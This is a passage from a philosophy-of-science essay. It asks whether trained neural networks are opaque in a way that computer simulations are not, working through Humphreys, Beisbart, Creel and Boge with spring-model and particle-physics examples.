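# Whether Deep Learning Creates a New Kind of Opacity Beyond Computer Simulation

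## What does it mean for a computation to be opaque?

Scientists rely on computers for calculations that no person could do by hand. In climate science, astrophysics and much of engineering, they usually use computer simulations, programs that calculate step by step how a model of some system behaves. The real system that researchers want to learn about, such as the Earth's climate, is the simulation's target. Many of these fields now also use deep neural networks, which are functions with many layers of simple units. An automatic procedure called training sets the numbers in a network by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's error on data.

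Computer simulations and neural networks can both leave their users unable to say why a result came out as it did. Philosophers of science call this epistemic opacity ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). They have discussed it in connection with simulations since 2004, and they disagree about whether that discussion also covers networks. According to the new-kind view, trained networks are opaque in a way that simulations are not, while according to the degree view, networks have more of the same opacity. If the degree view is right, much of what researchers have learned from decades of checking simulations whose steps they cannot follow should also apply to networks.

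### Humphreys's definition

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced this notion of opacity in *Extending Ourselves* (2004), a book about computational science. He observed that in many simulations the path from the initial to the final state is opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". Philosophers still use his remark. For example, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) applies it to simulations of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, then extends the notion to deep networks.

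Five years later, Humphreys (2009) gave a general definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, a reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Philosophers were thus debating whether simulations raised anything new well before they asked the same about networks. Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a given time if X does not know every "epistemically relevant" element of the process at that time.

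The definition refers to a process, an agent, unknown elements of the process, and their relevance. For a simulation, the process is the computation that leads from the abstract model to the output. The agent is whoever wants to know something at a given time, so a program can be opaque to the person who runs it but not to the person who wrote it. One unknown element is enough to make the process opaque, provided it is relevant. Humphreys says that relevance depends on the kind of process. His example is a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a step that another finds trivial.

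He also defines a stronger form of opacity. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. He holds that most simulations are opaque to humans in this sense because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

Humphreys's definition depends on which elements of a computation are relevant, and this causes a problem. The philosopher Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that one can divide a computation into elements in many ways. If each element is something like the state of the model on a given date, the elements are plainly relevant, but they are few and a scientist can read them off the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If each element is a single addition or multiplication, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each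 one matters. The definition needs elements that are both relevant and too numerous to know, but it does not specify which elements those are.

### Knowing the steps and understanding the result

Beisbart argues that even if someone repaired the definition and settled which steps matter, knowing all of them would not be enough to understand why the result arose. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation run and has checked every step. She knows that a certain variable exceeded 1 at one step, and that at the step before, it exceeded 0.8 and two other variables each exceeded 0.1. But she may not see that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, and she may be unable to say what would have happened if one of the steps had gone differently.

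Beisbart therefore defines opacity more broadly. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists, having set it up and applied it for the first time, find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. His example is a run of the British climate model HadCM3 in which global average sea level rose by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists could try to explain that figure through the physics of the hardware, the sequence of computations, or the model climate itself. The first two are hopeless for a human being, but the third is manageable, since a scientist can know the starting state and the model's equations, and have good grounds for thinking that the program solves them properly. Knowing an explanation is therefore fairly easy, but understanding is much harder, because it includes the ability to say how the 0.44 would change if the modellers treated clouds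 differently, or what they would have to change to get 0.32. They can rerun the program to find out, but each run uses a lot of computing time and covers only one case.

A computation can be opaque even if its rules are simple. Beisbart mentions Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by rules a child can learn, yet it is very hard to grasp why a given pattern emerges.

On this account opacity comes in degrees, and Beisbart notes that it can make sense of the claim that machine learning is more opaque than simulation, though he leaves open whether the claim is true. His notion seems closer than Humphreys's to what troubles working scientists. It has a drawback for the present dispute, because if opacity is simply difficulty in understanding outcomes, almost any contrast between simulations and networks will look like a difference of degree. Humphreys's four parts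 are more useful for identifying where a difference lies.

### How a simulation is built

A very small simulation illustrates what its makers know before they run it. It models a damped oscillator, such as a mass on a spring that is pulled to one side, released, and slowed by friction.

The modeller first describes the target: the spring pulls the mass back in proportion to its displacement, and friction opposes its motion in proportion to its speed. The description becomes an equation,

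m·a = −k·x − r·v

where x is the position of the mass, v its velocity, a its acceleration, m its mass, k the stiffness of the spring and r the strength of the friction. Let m be 1 kilogram, k be 4 newtons per metre and r be 0.5 kilograms per second, so that a = −4x − 0.5v.

The equation describes continuous motion, and a digital computer works in separate steps. The modeller therefore replaces it with a rule for jumping from one moment to the next, which is called discretisation. The simplest such rule, with a step of 0.1 seconds, is:

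new position = old position + 0.1 × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + 0.1 × old acceleration

A programmer turns the rule into code, and the computer runs it. The table below shows the first three steps, starting from a position of 1 metre and a velocity of zero. The last column gives the true solution of the original equation.

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | True position (m) |
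|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −4.00 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | −0.400 | −3.80 | 0.980 |
| 0.2 | 0.960 | −0.780 | −3.45 | 0.924 |
| 0.3 | 0.882 | −1.125 | −2.97 | 0.834 |

The simulated mass lags behind the true one because the rule treats the velocity as constant during each step. Halving the step to 0.05 seconds brings the position at 0.3 seconds down to 0.856, which roughly halves the error. Because of such errors, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) warns that simulations, strictly speaking, give only approximate solutions to the original equations. Practitioners use "verification" for the check on that approximation and "validation" for the separate check on whether the equations suit the target.

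Every symbol in the program had a meaning before the run began. The 4 is the stiffness of the spring, and raising the 0.5 to 0.6 adds friction. A climate model is built the same way but has far more numbers, including some adjustable parameters that modellers set by fitting results to observations. Simulations in the social sciences often start from rules for individual agents instead of equations, but someone also wrote those rules with a meaning in mind.

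### How a network is built

Now suppose that a researcher has never heard of stiffness or friction, but has a long recording of the spring: its position and velocity at many moments, each paired with its position 0.1 seconds later. The researcher can train a network to predict the later position from the earlier state. With a single layer of units between input and output (a "hidden" layer), the network is this pair of formulas:

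h = max(0, W·z + b)

y = q·h + d

The input z is a list of two numbers, position and velocity. W is a table of weights that multiply the inputs, and b is a list of offsets. The "max" replaces any negative result with zero. Without it, the network could represent only straight-line relations. The list h holds the outputs of the hidden units. The network multiplies these by further weights q and adds an offset d to produce its prediction y. A deep network repeats the first formula several times, feeding each layer's output to the next. With two hidden units, the spring network has nine adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are usually written together as θ.

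At the start the parameters are random, and the predictions are bad. The researcher chooses a measure of how bad, the loss, which here is the average squared difference between prediction and recorded value. Training then applies one rule again and again:

new θ = old θ − step size × gradient of the loss

The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters moves each one in the direction that lowers the loss.

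One update on a single example illustrates the rule. Suppose the weights into the first hidden unit are 0.5 (for position) and −0.3 (for velocity), the weights into the second are 0.2 and 0.8, the output weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and all offsets are zero. The input is the spring at release, with position 1 and velocity 0, and the recorded later position is 0.98. The hidden units output 0.5 and 0.2, so the prediction is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, and the loss is (0.38 − 0.98)² = 0.36. The gradient for the first output weight is 2 × (0.38 − 0.98) × 0.5 = −0.6. With a step size of 0.1, that weight moves from 0.60 to 0.66. Applying the rule to all the parameters together raises the prediction from 0.38 to 0.67 and cuts the loss to about 0.10. Real training uses many examples and a great many updates.

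The researcher decided what the inputs and the output mean, and picked the number of units, the loss and the step size. The update rule set the weights, including the 0.66, and no one chose that number to represent a stiffness, a friction or anything else about springs. The weights may still have meaning, and perhaps some combination of them tracks the friction quite closely. But someone would have to discover that after training, whereas in the simulation someone put the friction in.

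Anyone with a neural network's file can read every parameter and recompute every output. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore describes networks as structurally transparent. It attributes the difficulty of understanding them to the features they learn (the properties of the input that they respond to), which people cannot readily interpret.

### Three kinds of transparency

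A network may be transparent in one respect and opaque in another. The philosopher Creel names three such respects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*.

Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Climate modellers can lose it when they add local fixes that have no theoretical motivation and serve only to make the program work. After enough fixes, the program may no longer execute the algorithm described in its documentation.

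Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements the algorithm. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, implemented the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that their field had not noticed, although everyone knew what the packages were supposed to calculate.

Run transparency is knowing what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data from a telescope carried by a balloon by flipping bits in its electronics, and nobody could discover this by reading the program.

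Creel argues that a person can have any one of the three without the others. This counts against Humphreys, who, as she reads him, expected anyone who knew the steps to know the algorithm too. She also rejects his emphasis on speed, because even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, and one can inspect the logs afterwards. Checking the logs of a very large program would take longer than a human life, and a person who somehow finished might, like Susan, still not see how the steps combine to produce the result.

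In machine learning, Creel distinguishes the learning algorithm from the learned algorithm. Researchers know the learning algorithm, which in the spring example is the update rule, because they wrote it. The learned algorithm is whatever the network does after training. If the network is small enough, a person could trace how every unit responds to a new image and predict the classification, but still not know why the network classifies images correctly or how much each unit contributes. According to Creel, the learned algorithm therefore lacks functional transparency. This gives the degree view some support, because a heavily patched climate model lacks functional transparency too.

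### What would make an opacity new

Most differences between networks and simulations don't affect whether networks are opaque in a new way. Four possible differences do seem relevant, and each can serve as a test.

- A different unknown: what people fail to know about networks is something that they do know about simulations.
- A different source: the ignorance comes about in another way.
- A different remedy: what would remove the opacity of a simulation would not remove that of a network.
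- Persistence: the opacity would remain for an agent with unlimited computing power.

The first test bears most directly on the definition because it concerns the unknown elements themselves. In the spring simulation we know the model, and the only difficulty is that there may be too many steps to follow, but in the trained network the model itself might also be unknown. Humphreys came to hold a similar view. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that he later described deep networks as having "representational opacity", and infers that no one can tell how such a model represents the phenomenon of interest. But Humphreys also used the term for our ignorance of how the parameters change during training, which looks much more like the old problem of too many steps. Applying the test therefore requires distinguishing how-opacity (not knowing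 how a network comes to change its function in response to data) from what-opacity (not knowing what it has learned from the data).

A difference in source is easier to establish but proves less. Boge and Grünke's *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* studies particle physics, where both tools are in regular use. It traces the opacity of simulations to complexity and treats that of deep learning separately. But the concept of opacity allowed for more than one source from the beginning. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extending Ourselves*, a review of Humphreys's 2004 book, lists two: a process may be too fast to follow, or no explicit algorithm may link inputs to outputs. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* notes another source, restricted access, but a company that keeps its code secret has hardly created a new kind of opacity in the sense at issue. A new source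 matters mainly if it changes what is unknown or how the opacity can be remedied.

On remedies, Humphreys makes a helpful concession to Frigg and Reiss. If mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that are now intractable, he says, the opacity between model and application would disappear. The spring happens to have such a solution:

x(t) = e^(−0.25t) · (cos 1.984t + 0.126 sin 1.984t)

One can see from the first factor how friction shrinks the swing over time, without calculating any steps. It is hard to say what would give a similar understanding of a network. A trained network is already an explicit formula, but it is very long and nobody has interpreted its symbols. If a shorter calculation would remove the simulation's opacity, but the network needs an interpretation instead, then the two differ on this test.

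The test of persistence is whether a computation would remain opaque to Laplace's demon, an intellect imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace that can calculate anything. In *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, Boge and Grünke distinguish fundamental opacity from contingent kinds and ask whether any kind is unique to machine learning. In a seminar on the same subject, Grünke asked whether these opacities depend on the nature of the agent. If a network would not be opaque to the demon, then its opacity is due to human limits, as is the essential opacity of simulations on Humphreys's account.

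Humphreys would distrust this test. He calls it a "philosophical fantasy" to reason from a future computer that calculates all states in no time, and he thinks philosophers of science should attend to what people can do in practice. Since people do science, this is a good reason not to use the test to dismiss opacity as unimportant, but it is a weaker objection to using the test to distinguish kinds of opacity. Susan's case shows a difficulty in applying the test, though. An agent with unlimited computing power could rerun the spring program, or the spring network, under every possible change of input and parameter, and so answer any question about what would have happened, without having the concept of friction.

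## What is the argument that trained networks are opaque in a new way?

In the spring example, training could make the network depend on the effects of friction without the researcher knowing. The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2022 that this kind of ignorance has no counterpart in computer simulation. Boge's summary in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* is that networks are opaque in all the ways that complex simulations are, and that scientists also don't know what information a network has extracted from the data.

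### The argument in steps

Boge does not number his premises, but the argument seems to go as follows.

1. Modellers who build a simulation start by conceptualising the target. Researchers who train a network start by conceptualising data. A simulation therefore has a link to its target before anyone runs it, while researchers have to establish the network's link to the target after training.
2. Researchers give meanings to a network's inputs and outputs, but not to its parameters.
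3. Training makes the network depend on features of the data that nobody specified, and its predictive success rests on these features.
4. The features matter for what scientists want to know, because they account for the network's success and may point to the mechanisms that produced the data.
5. Scientists who use the network generally do not know what the features are.
6. So the network is epistemically opaque, in Humphreys's sense, with regard to what it has learned as well as how it learned it.
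7. Simulations have no such opacity, because the algorithm that people wrote with the target in mind already holds the information about why inputs lead to outputs.
8. Therefore trained networks are opaque in a way that simulations are not.

Boge keeps Humphreys's definition and fills in its four parts. The agent can be almost any scientist, including the computer scientists who design networks. The process is training, as it is for how-opacity. The unknown elements are the features, which are relevant for the reasons in the fourth premise. Because the process is the same, Boge describes two dimensions of one opacity, and he offers a criterion for treating them as independent.

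### Starting from the target or from the data

The spring simulation was built from a description of the forces on the mass, while the spring network was trained on a recording of the mass's motion. Both still produce the same type of output, hypothetical positions of the mass.

Conceptualising data can take a lot of physics. Boge's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its detectors register energy that particles deposit as they pass through. Physicists reconstruct tracks from these deposits and assign each track a particle type and a momentum. To train a network, they also need labelled examples, such as "signal" for collisions that produced a particle of interest and "background" for the rest. After training, they must work out what the network's function stands for, here roughly how much more probable the data are if that particle exists than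 if it does not. They need all of this before they can treat an excess of signal events as evidence for the particle. Someone who no longer knew what the inputs stood for could still run the network, but could not say what its predictions were about.

Boge admits that simulations do not always keep a clear link to the target. Modellers of a complicated system may adjust the parts of their program to one another for years, until some parts no longer mean what they originally did. He thinks modellers can in principle improve the situation, for example by tracing the relations between the parts or by replacing unrealistic assumptions when they get better computers.

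The difference in starting points does not prove much by itself. If researchers could always establish the link to the target after training, they would eventually understand a network as well as they understand a simulation. The premises about parameters and features must therefore provide a reason to think that establishing this link is often difficult or impossible.

### Parameters without content

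Boge compares the two systems in the spring example, the equation of a damped oscillator and a network with two hidden units. The equation can describe a mass on a spring, the concentration of a chemical or the size of a population, and its letters take on new meanings in each case. Reinterpreting the network's inputs changes the meaning of its output, but the weights still have no assigned meaning. Boge calls such models instrumental, meaning that they can predict well even though most of their symbols stand for nothing.

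A small calculation with the spring network supports him. The weights into its first hidden unit were 0.5 and −0.3, and the unit's output weight was 0.6. If we double the weights going in, to 1.0 and −0.6, and halve the weight going out, to 0.3, the network makes the same prediction for every input. The value 0.5 therefore cannot measure anything about the spring.

Similarly, doubling the mass, stiffness and friction in the simulation leaves the simulated motion unchanged. But the program then describes a heavier mass on a stiffer spring, and we can check that description by weighing the real mass. The modeller gave the numbers a meaning beyond their effect on the output. Nobody did this for the network's weights, so there is nothing to measure them against.

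*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) defends a similar premise, that in general nobody can interpret a trained network's formula in terms of the target in a way that shows how its parts contribute to the output. It also says that we cannot know which algorithm a network implements, because the algorithm develops during training. That seems too strong as a general claim, since someone might still find a meaning in the weights even though nobody assigned one.

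A lack of content is also not special to networks, as Boge himself says. He puts networks in the same class as some older models that scientists fitted to observations without a theory behind them. One is the Rydberg formula, which gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

1/λ = R · (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here λ is the wavelength, R is a constant, and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, with n₂ the larger. The formula predicts the wavelengths correctly but does not explain them. Physicists did not know what the whole numbers had to do with electrons until Niels Bohr developed his model of the atom. Still, anyone who reads the formula can see which pattern in the data it captures. Ordinary statistical models are similar. When researchers fit a bell curve to measurements, the data determine its two parameters, but the researchers already know that one gives the centre of the curve and the other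 its width. With a trained network, researchers usually have neither an explanation of the pattern nor a readable statement of it, and the lack of a readable statement matters more for the new-kind view.

A referee objected to Boge that training might give a network an internal model of the data, which people could learn from directly. For example, researchers have found units in image-classifying networks that respond to edges or to particular hues. Boge answers that models are tools that conscious agents use. He doubts that present networks are such agents, so he regards talk of a network's internal model as a metaphor.

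If there is no model inside the network, then "what the network has learned" has to mean something like the properties of the data on which the network's success depends, rather than the content of a model. Boge can accept this, because researchers can investigate those properties without settling whether anything in the network represents them.

*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues more narrowly that scientists who use generic networks do not carry out the interpretive work that normally makes a model represent its target. But when they constrain a network's design for theoretical reasons, those constraints may indirectly supply some of the interpretation. The premise about parameters is therefore most secure for generic networks, such as the one trained on the spring.

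### The particle-physics benchmark

Boge says it is an empirical matter whether training finds features that nobody specified. His main evidence comes from *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning* (Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson, 2014), which tested whether deep networks could do without the quantities that physicists normally calculate by hand before they sort collisions.

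In their main test, the signal was a hypothetical process in which a heavy, electrically neutral Higgs boson decays by way of a charged one. The background was the production of a pair of top quarks. Both processes end in two W bosons and two bottom quarks, so the networks had to distinguish them by how the particles moved. All the collisions came from computer simulations, so the researchers knew the right label for each.

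They prepared two sets of inputs. The raw set had 21 quantities, mainly the momenta and directions of the observed particles, together with the momentum that invisible particles had carried away and tags for jets that probably came from bottom quarks. (A jet is a narrow spray of particles.) The other set had seven quantities that physicists had constructed from the raw ones. These were invariant masses. If a particle A decays into B and C, physicists can recover its mass from the energies E and momenta p of the products:

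m_A² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|²

Suppose two jets each have an energy of 62.5 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) and negligible mass of their own. If they fly apart in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and the formula gives a mass of 125 GeV, about that of the known Higgs boson. If they move at right angles, it gives 88 GeV, and if they move side by side, it gives zero. No single raw measurement is enough to determine the mass, because it depends on both energies and the angle between the jets.

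Baldi and colleagues used 2.6 million simulated collisions for training and 100,000 for validation to choose the design of their deep network. They settled on five layers, with 300 units in each hidden layer. For comparison, they trained shallow networks with one hidden layer of 300 units, and boosted decision trees, which combine many simple sorting rules. They trained each network five times from different random starting weights and tested the results on another 500,000 simulated collisions.

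Each score below is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen signal event above a randomly chosen background event, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting would give 1.

| Method | Raw measurements | Physicists' masses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The shallow network did better with the masses than with the raw measurements, and better still with both. The deep network did better with the raw measurements than with the masses, and adding the masses to the raw measurements raised its score by only 0.005. In a sample with 100 signal events and about 1,000 background events, the shallow network with all the inputs would give an expected significance of 3.7 standard deviations. The deep network would give 4.9 from the raw measurements alone, close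 to the five that particle physicists usually require before announcing a discovery.

Baldi and colleagues concluded that deep networks "are automatically discovering the insight contained in the high-level features". These high-level features are the masses that physicists calculate. Boge considers the features the networks discovered a clear example of the unknown "what".

### What the scores leave open

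The inference from scores to features is indirect, and other results in the same paper complicate it. The shallow network no longer scored higher on the masses than on the raw measurements when it had 10,000 hidden units. It scored 0.789 on the masses and 0.790 on the raw measurements. Yet the same wide network scored 0.841 when it received both sets, so it was not extracting the same information from each. Equal scores on two sets of inputs are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to derive one set from the other.

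The better evidence is that adding the masses as inputs hardly helped the deep network, though it helped the wide shallow network a lot. Physicists calculate the masses from the raw measurements, so the extra inputs mainly offered the same information in a more convenient form. Size does not explain the difference, since the wide shallow network had 300,001 parameters and the deep one 279,901. The deep network had apparently already extracted from the raw measurements most of what the masses could contribute to the task. In a separate test, the team trained deep networks to output the seven masses, and they did so fairly accurately. Such networks can therefore compute the masses, but the test does not show that the classifier computed them or anything like them.

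Baldi and colleagues also looked at which collisions the networks selected. They set thresholds so that a deep network given raw inputs and a shallow network given the masses each rejected 90 percent of the background. The shallow network mostly kept events with masses close to the values typical of the signal. The deep network kept those and also signal events with other masses. The researchers' "likely explanation" is that the deep network had found the region physicists already knew and other ways to separate signal from background.

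I think these further ways are a better example for Boge's purposes than the masses, which physicists knew about before the experiment. A deep network that received only the masses scored 0.800, while one that received the raw measurements scored 0.880. The difference must come from something the seven masses leave out, and the paper does not identify it.

How much this happens depends on the task. The paper's second test involved supersymmetric particles, which are also hypothetical. On the raw measurements, the best deep network scored 0.876 and a shallow network scored 0.867. Adding the physicists' features raised the deep network's score to 0.879. The team took this as a sign that constructing more features would reveal little.

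In *Foundations of automatic feature extraction at LHC*, Bhardwaj, Konar and Ngairangbam (2024) review the methods from the following decade. They reject the idea that networks are replacing the expert who designs physical variables, and report that physics-inspired feature extractors have many advantages, some beyond making the features easier to understand. This weakens any claim that researchers have to give up their own concepts to get good predictions, but not the premise that training can find features nobody specified, which the 2014 results support quite well.

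Boge's second example comes from biology. A team at DeepMind trained a network to predict distances between the amino acids of a protein, as a step towards predicting the protein's shape. They then measured which parts of the input most influenced the predictions. The results suggested that the network was using information about smaller structures within the protein, although the amino-acid data did not show those structures explicitly. As in the physics case, the researchers could recognise the features because they already knew a lot about the objects. Boge expects more trouble when a network detects something scientists don't yet have a concept for, and he thinks this could create a gap between discovery and explanation.

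### Why Boge does not count how-opacity as new

The details of training are hard to follow. Baldi and colleagues trained their networks on 2.6 million collisions, going through the data between 200 and 1,000 times and updating the networks after every 100 collisions. Even 200 passes take 5.2 million updates, each of which can change some 280,000 parameters. Every update follows a rule that the researchers chose, but there are too many updates for anyone to survey, and they build on one another. Boge therefore attributes how-opacity to the complexity of the algorithm, which is also how philosophers usually explain the opacity of simulations.

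*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes failing to understand the function a network has learned from failing to understand how the network learned it. It links the second failure to three properties that also limit researchers' understanding of complex natural systems. If that is correct, how-opacity is continuous with the opacity found in much of science besides simulation.

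Boge also doubts that how-opacity does much harm to scientific understanding. He borrows an example from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. The economist Thomas Schelling built a model in which two groups of agents move around a board, and showed that even a modest preference for neighbours of one's own group can produce segregated neighbourhoods. One can learn this without knowing which programming language the model was written in, or even whether it ran on a computer or a checkerboard. In the same way, Boge thinks, scientists don't need to follow a network's training in detail to learn about the target. If they use a network and still lack understanding, it must be because they don't know something else, and he suggests that this is what the network has learned.

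### Why a simulation is supposed to have no counterpart

Boge considers the objection that simulations are opaque in the same way, since they also start from data, namely the initial values, and scientists may not know which features of those values make a simulation succeed. He replies that the two cases differ in where the relevant information is. In a simulation, everything that determines how the initial values lead to the output is in the algorithm, which comes from a conceptualisation of the target and not from the initial values.

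For example, to explain why the simulated mass on the spring is at 0.882 metres after 0.3 seconds, we cite the stiffness, the friction and the length of the time step, all of which the modeller wrote into the program. The initial position only sets where the motion starts.

The reply is not sufficient as it stands, because a trained network's file also contains everything that determines how its inputs lead to its outputs. If "holding the information" means only this, networks and simulations are alike. The reply works only if the simulation holds the information in terms its makers understand and the network does not. So the claim that simulations have no counterpart depends on the premise that a network's parameters lack content, and on modellers knowing what their programs contain.

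Ignorance about a simulation can also resemble what-opacity. In Beisbart's example of the climate model, scientists may find it very hard to say which processes are responsible for a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres, just as the physicists didn't know what drove the deep network's score. But the climate scientists have a list of candidates, because clouds, ocean currents and ice are each represented in the program. They just don't know how much each contributes. The physicists could draw up a list too, starting with the seven masses, but nothing guaranteed that the right feature was on it. This seems to be the real difference that Boge has found. It is greatest when the simulation's list is complete and the network's features are unfamiliar, and it shrinks as either condition fails.

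### Humphreys and representational opacity

According to the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), Humphreys realised about thirty years ago that debates about Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers, might be relevant to connectionist models, the neural networks of the time. Physicists used some simulations whose workings they could not follow, so a network's inscrutability need not be an objection to using it either. This is close to the degree view.

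In his 2004 book, though, Humphreys also mentioned a problem specific to networks. *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon* reports that he was discussing the argument that connectionist models cannot explain how thinking achieves its goals. He blamed both the lack of an explicit algorithm at the right level of description and "the inscrutability of the hidden units that are initially trained". Boge and Grünke object that there is an explicit algorithm at the level of programming, and that the missing one is at a level people can understand. That is fair, but Humphreys had already limited his claim to the right level of description.

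The term "representational opacity" came later. In 2017 Rafael Alvarado and Humphreys made it one of three central concepts in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, an essay on the cultural and economic effects of big data. They discuss representations with features that match no familiar concept in language, and ask whether some of them might remain permanently unknowable. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti reconstructs the idea in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. In 2020 Humphreys added that people build a network's hardware, software and architecture, but the computer constructs the details of its internal representations, which may refer to aspects of reality that humans are not used to and perhaps cannot interpret.

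According to Ratti, by 2021 Humphreys was describing the representations in deep networks as implicit and distributed. A representation is implicit if people have to make inferences or transformations to find out what it refers to, and with deep networks they often don't know how to do this. It is distributed if many units help represent one feature and each unit helps represent many features. In most scientific models, by contrast, each variable or parameter stands for one element of the phenomenon.

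Even the spring network has a distributed structure. The best possible prediction of the position 0.1 seconds later is about

0.980 × position + 0.097 × velocity

Without friction, the second number would be 0.099, so that small difference is some of the evidence of friction. When both hidden units are active, the network's multiplier for velocity is the sum of two products. With the starting weights it is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.14, and training has to bring it towards 0.097. No single weight determines the result, and the output weights 0.6 and 0.4 also affect the multiplier for position, so we cannot label them the friction part of the network. Here a short calculation recovers the multiplier, and someone who knows the equation can then work out the friction. With hundreds of thousands of weights and no equation, it is much less clear which calculation to do.

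Ratti illustrates the loss with psychiatry. Specialists who prepared brain images for a learning algorithm used to pick out features such as the thickness of the cortex, and they could justify each choice by the standards of their field. If the network constructs its own features from the pixels, they may not be able to tell whether those features mean anything in psychiatry. Ratti nevertheless thinks Humphreys overstated the consequences, because this opacity obstructs only some scientific goals and people still decide how to choose the data and evaluate the system. These objections concern how much control scientists lose, and they do little to weaken the claim that the representations are opaque.

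Humphreys and Boge thus agree on much of the diagnosis, but not on what is unknown. For Humphreys, it is the representations inside the machine. Boge is sceptical about such representations, and can instead state his argument in terms of the data features that the network's success depends on. His version seems easier to defend, because it doesn't need a theory of when a network represents something.

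### How Boge's view has changed

In his earlier paper with Grünke, Boge assessed both kinds of opacity differently. They argued that the opacity of the learning process differed in kind from that of simulations. They said that scientists intervene repeatedly to tune a simulation but leave the tuning of a network to an automatic procedure, and that the finished network does not show the steps that led to it. By 2022, Boge regarded how-opacity as an addition to the familiar opacity that comes from complexity.

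The earlier paper also distinguished how a machine learns from what it learns, but it described the unknown "what" as the physics that makes the network's success possible. Boge and Grünke called this model-opacity and speculated that it might defeat even Laplace's demon. They still judged every kind of opacity they identified to be continuous with opacity in science done without computers. This makes sense for model-opacity, since scientists with surprising data have always had to look for the mechanism behind the data. In 2022 Boge made this point himself and narrowed the unknown to the features that drive the network's success. His claim that simulations have no counterpart applies only to this narrower notion.

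In 2024 Boge described the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", a gap between scientific success and human understanding. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Boge worries about a network that, unlike the horse, really has picked up something important, but something researchers cannot grasp. He now attributes "functional concept proxies" to networks, meaning states that perform some of the functions of concepts but are not full concepts. This gives the inside of a network a larger role than in 2022, when he treated its internal model as a metaphor.

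Boge keeps his main claim in a contribution to a 2025 yearbook on the philosophy of technology, where he writes that "there seems to be a new dimension of opacity unique to AI systems". He again identifies this dimension with the question of what a system learns. His example is now a study in which physicists statistically removed information about particle masses from the data, and a network could then no longer classify the collisions.

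But Boge denies that networks are new in two other respects. They do not make opacity deeper, since a process can be opaque to some people, or to everyone, without any AI. Nor are they the first method to be opaque for reasons other than complexity. Makers of measuring instruments often know only approximately how their devices behave, and rely on tests and practical experience for the rest. Combining even a few such devices adds further uncertainty. Boge sees the same thing in small networks, where one could inspect every unit and still not know at first what each contributes. He therefore bases his claim that the opacity of networks is new on what is unknown about them, not on the source of the opacity.

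## Can what was learned stay unknown when how it was learned is understood?

Boge treats how-opacity as the familiar problem of long calculations, so his case for a new kind of opacity rests on what-opacity. If what-opacity were only a by-product of how-opacity, researchers would be ignorant of a network's features simply because they could not follow its training, and the new-kind view would reduce to the degree view. Boge therefore tries to show that the two kinds of opacity are independent.

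### Boge's criterion

He starts from the intuitive idea that two features of a process's opacity are independent if researchers can address them separately. He compares total opacity to a function of two variables, O(h, w), where h stands for "how" and w for "what". If someone can hold h fixed and watch O change as w varies, h and w are separate variables.

To make this usable, Boge counts two features of opacity as independent if researchers can address them with sets of variables that have no member in common and refer to different features of the process. The variables for how-opacity describe the method, such as the weights or the function each unit applies, while those for what-opacity describe the task, such as particle masses or the substructures of a protein.

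Boge needs only one clear case of each kind of opacity without the other to show that they are distinct. He concedes that many methods reduce both at once, and that reducing how-opacity first sometimes helps. Saliency maps, for instance, use the trained weights to mark the parts of an input that matter. This concession does little to weaken his distinction, because two kinds of opacity can differ even when the same method reduces both.

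### Following information through the layers

Boge's example for how-opacity is an experiment with artificial data. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured how much information each layer of a network carries about the input and about the correct output, and followed both quantities through training. Their measure is mutual information:

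I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the input X, in bits, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the layer's output T. The inputs were 4,096 equally likely strings of 12 binary digits, so H(X) was 12 bits. A layer that responds differently to every string carries all 12 bits, while one that only sorts the strings into two halves carries 1 bit.

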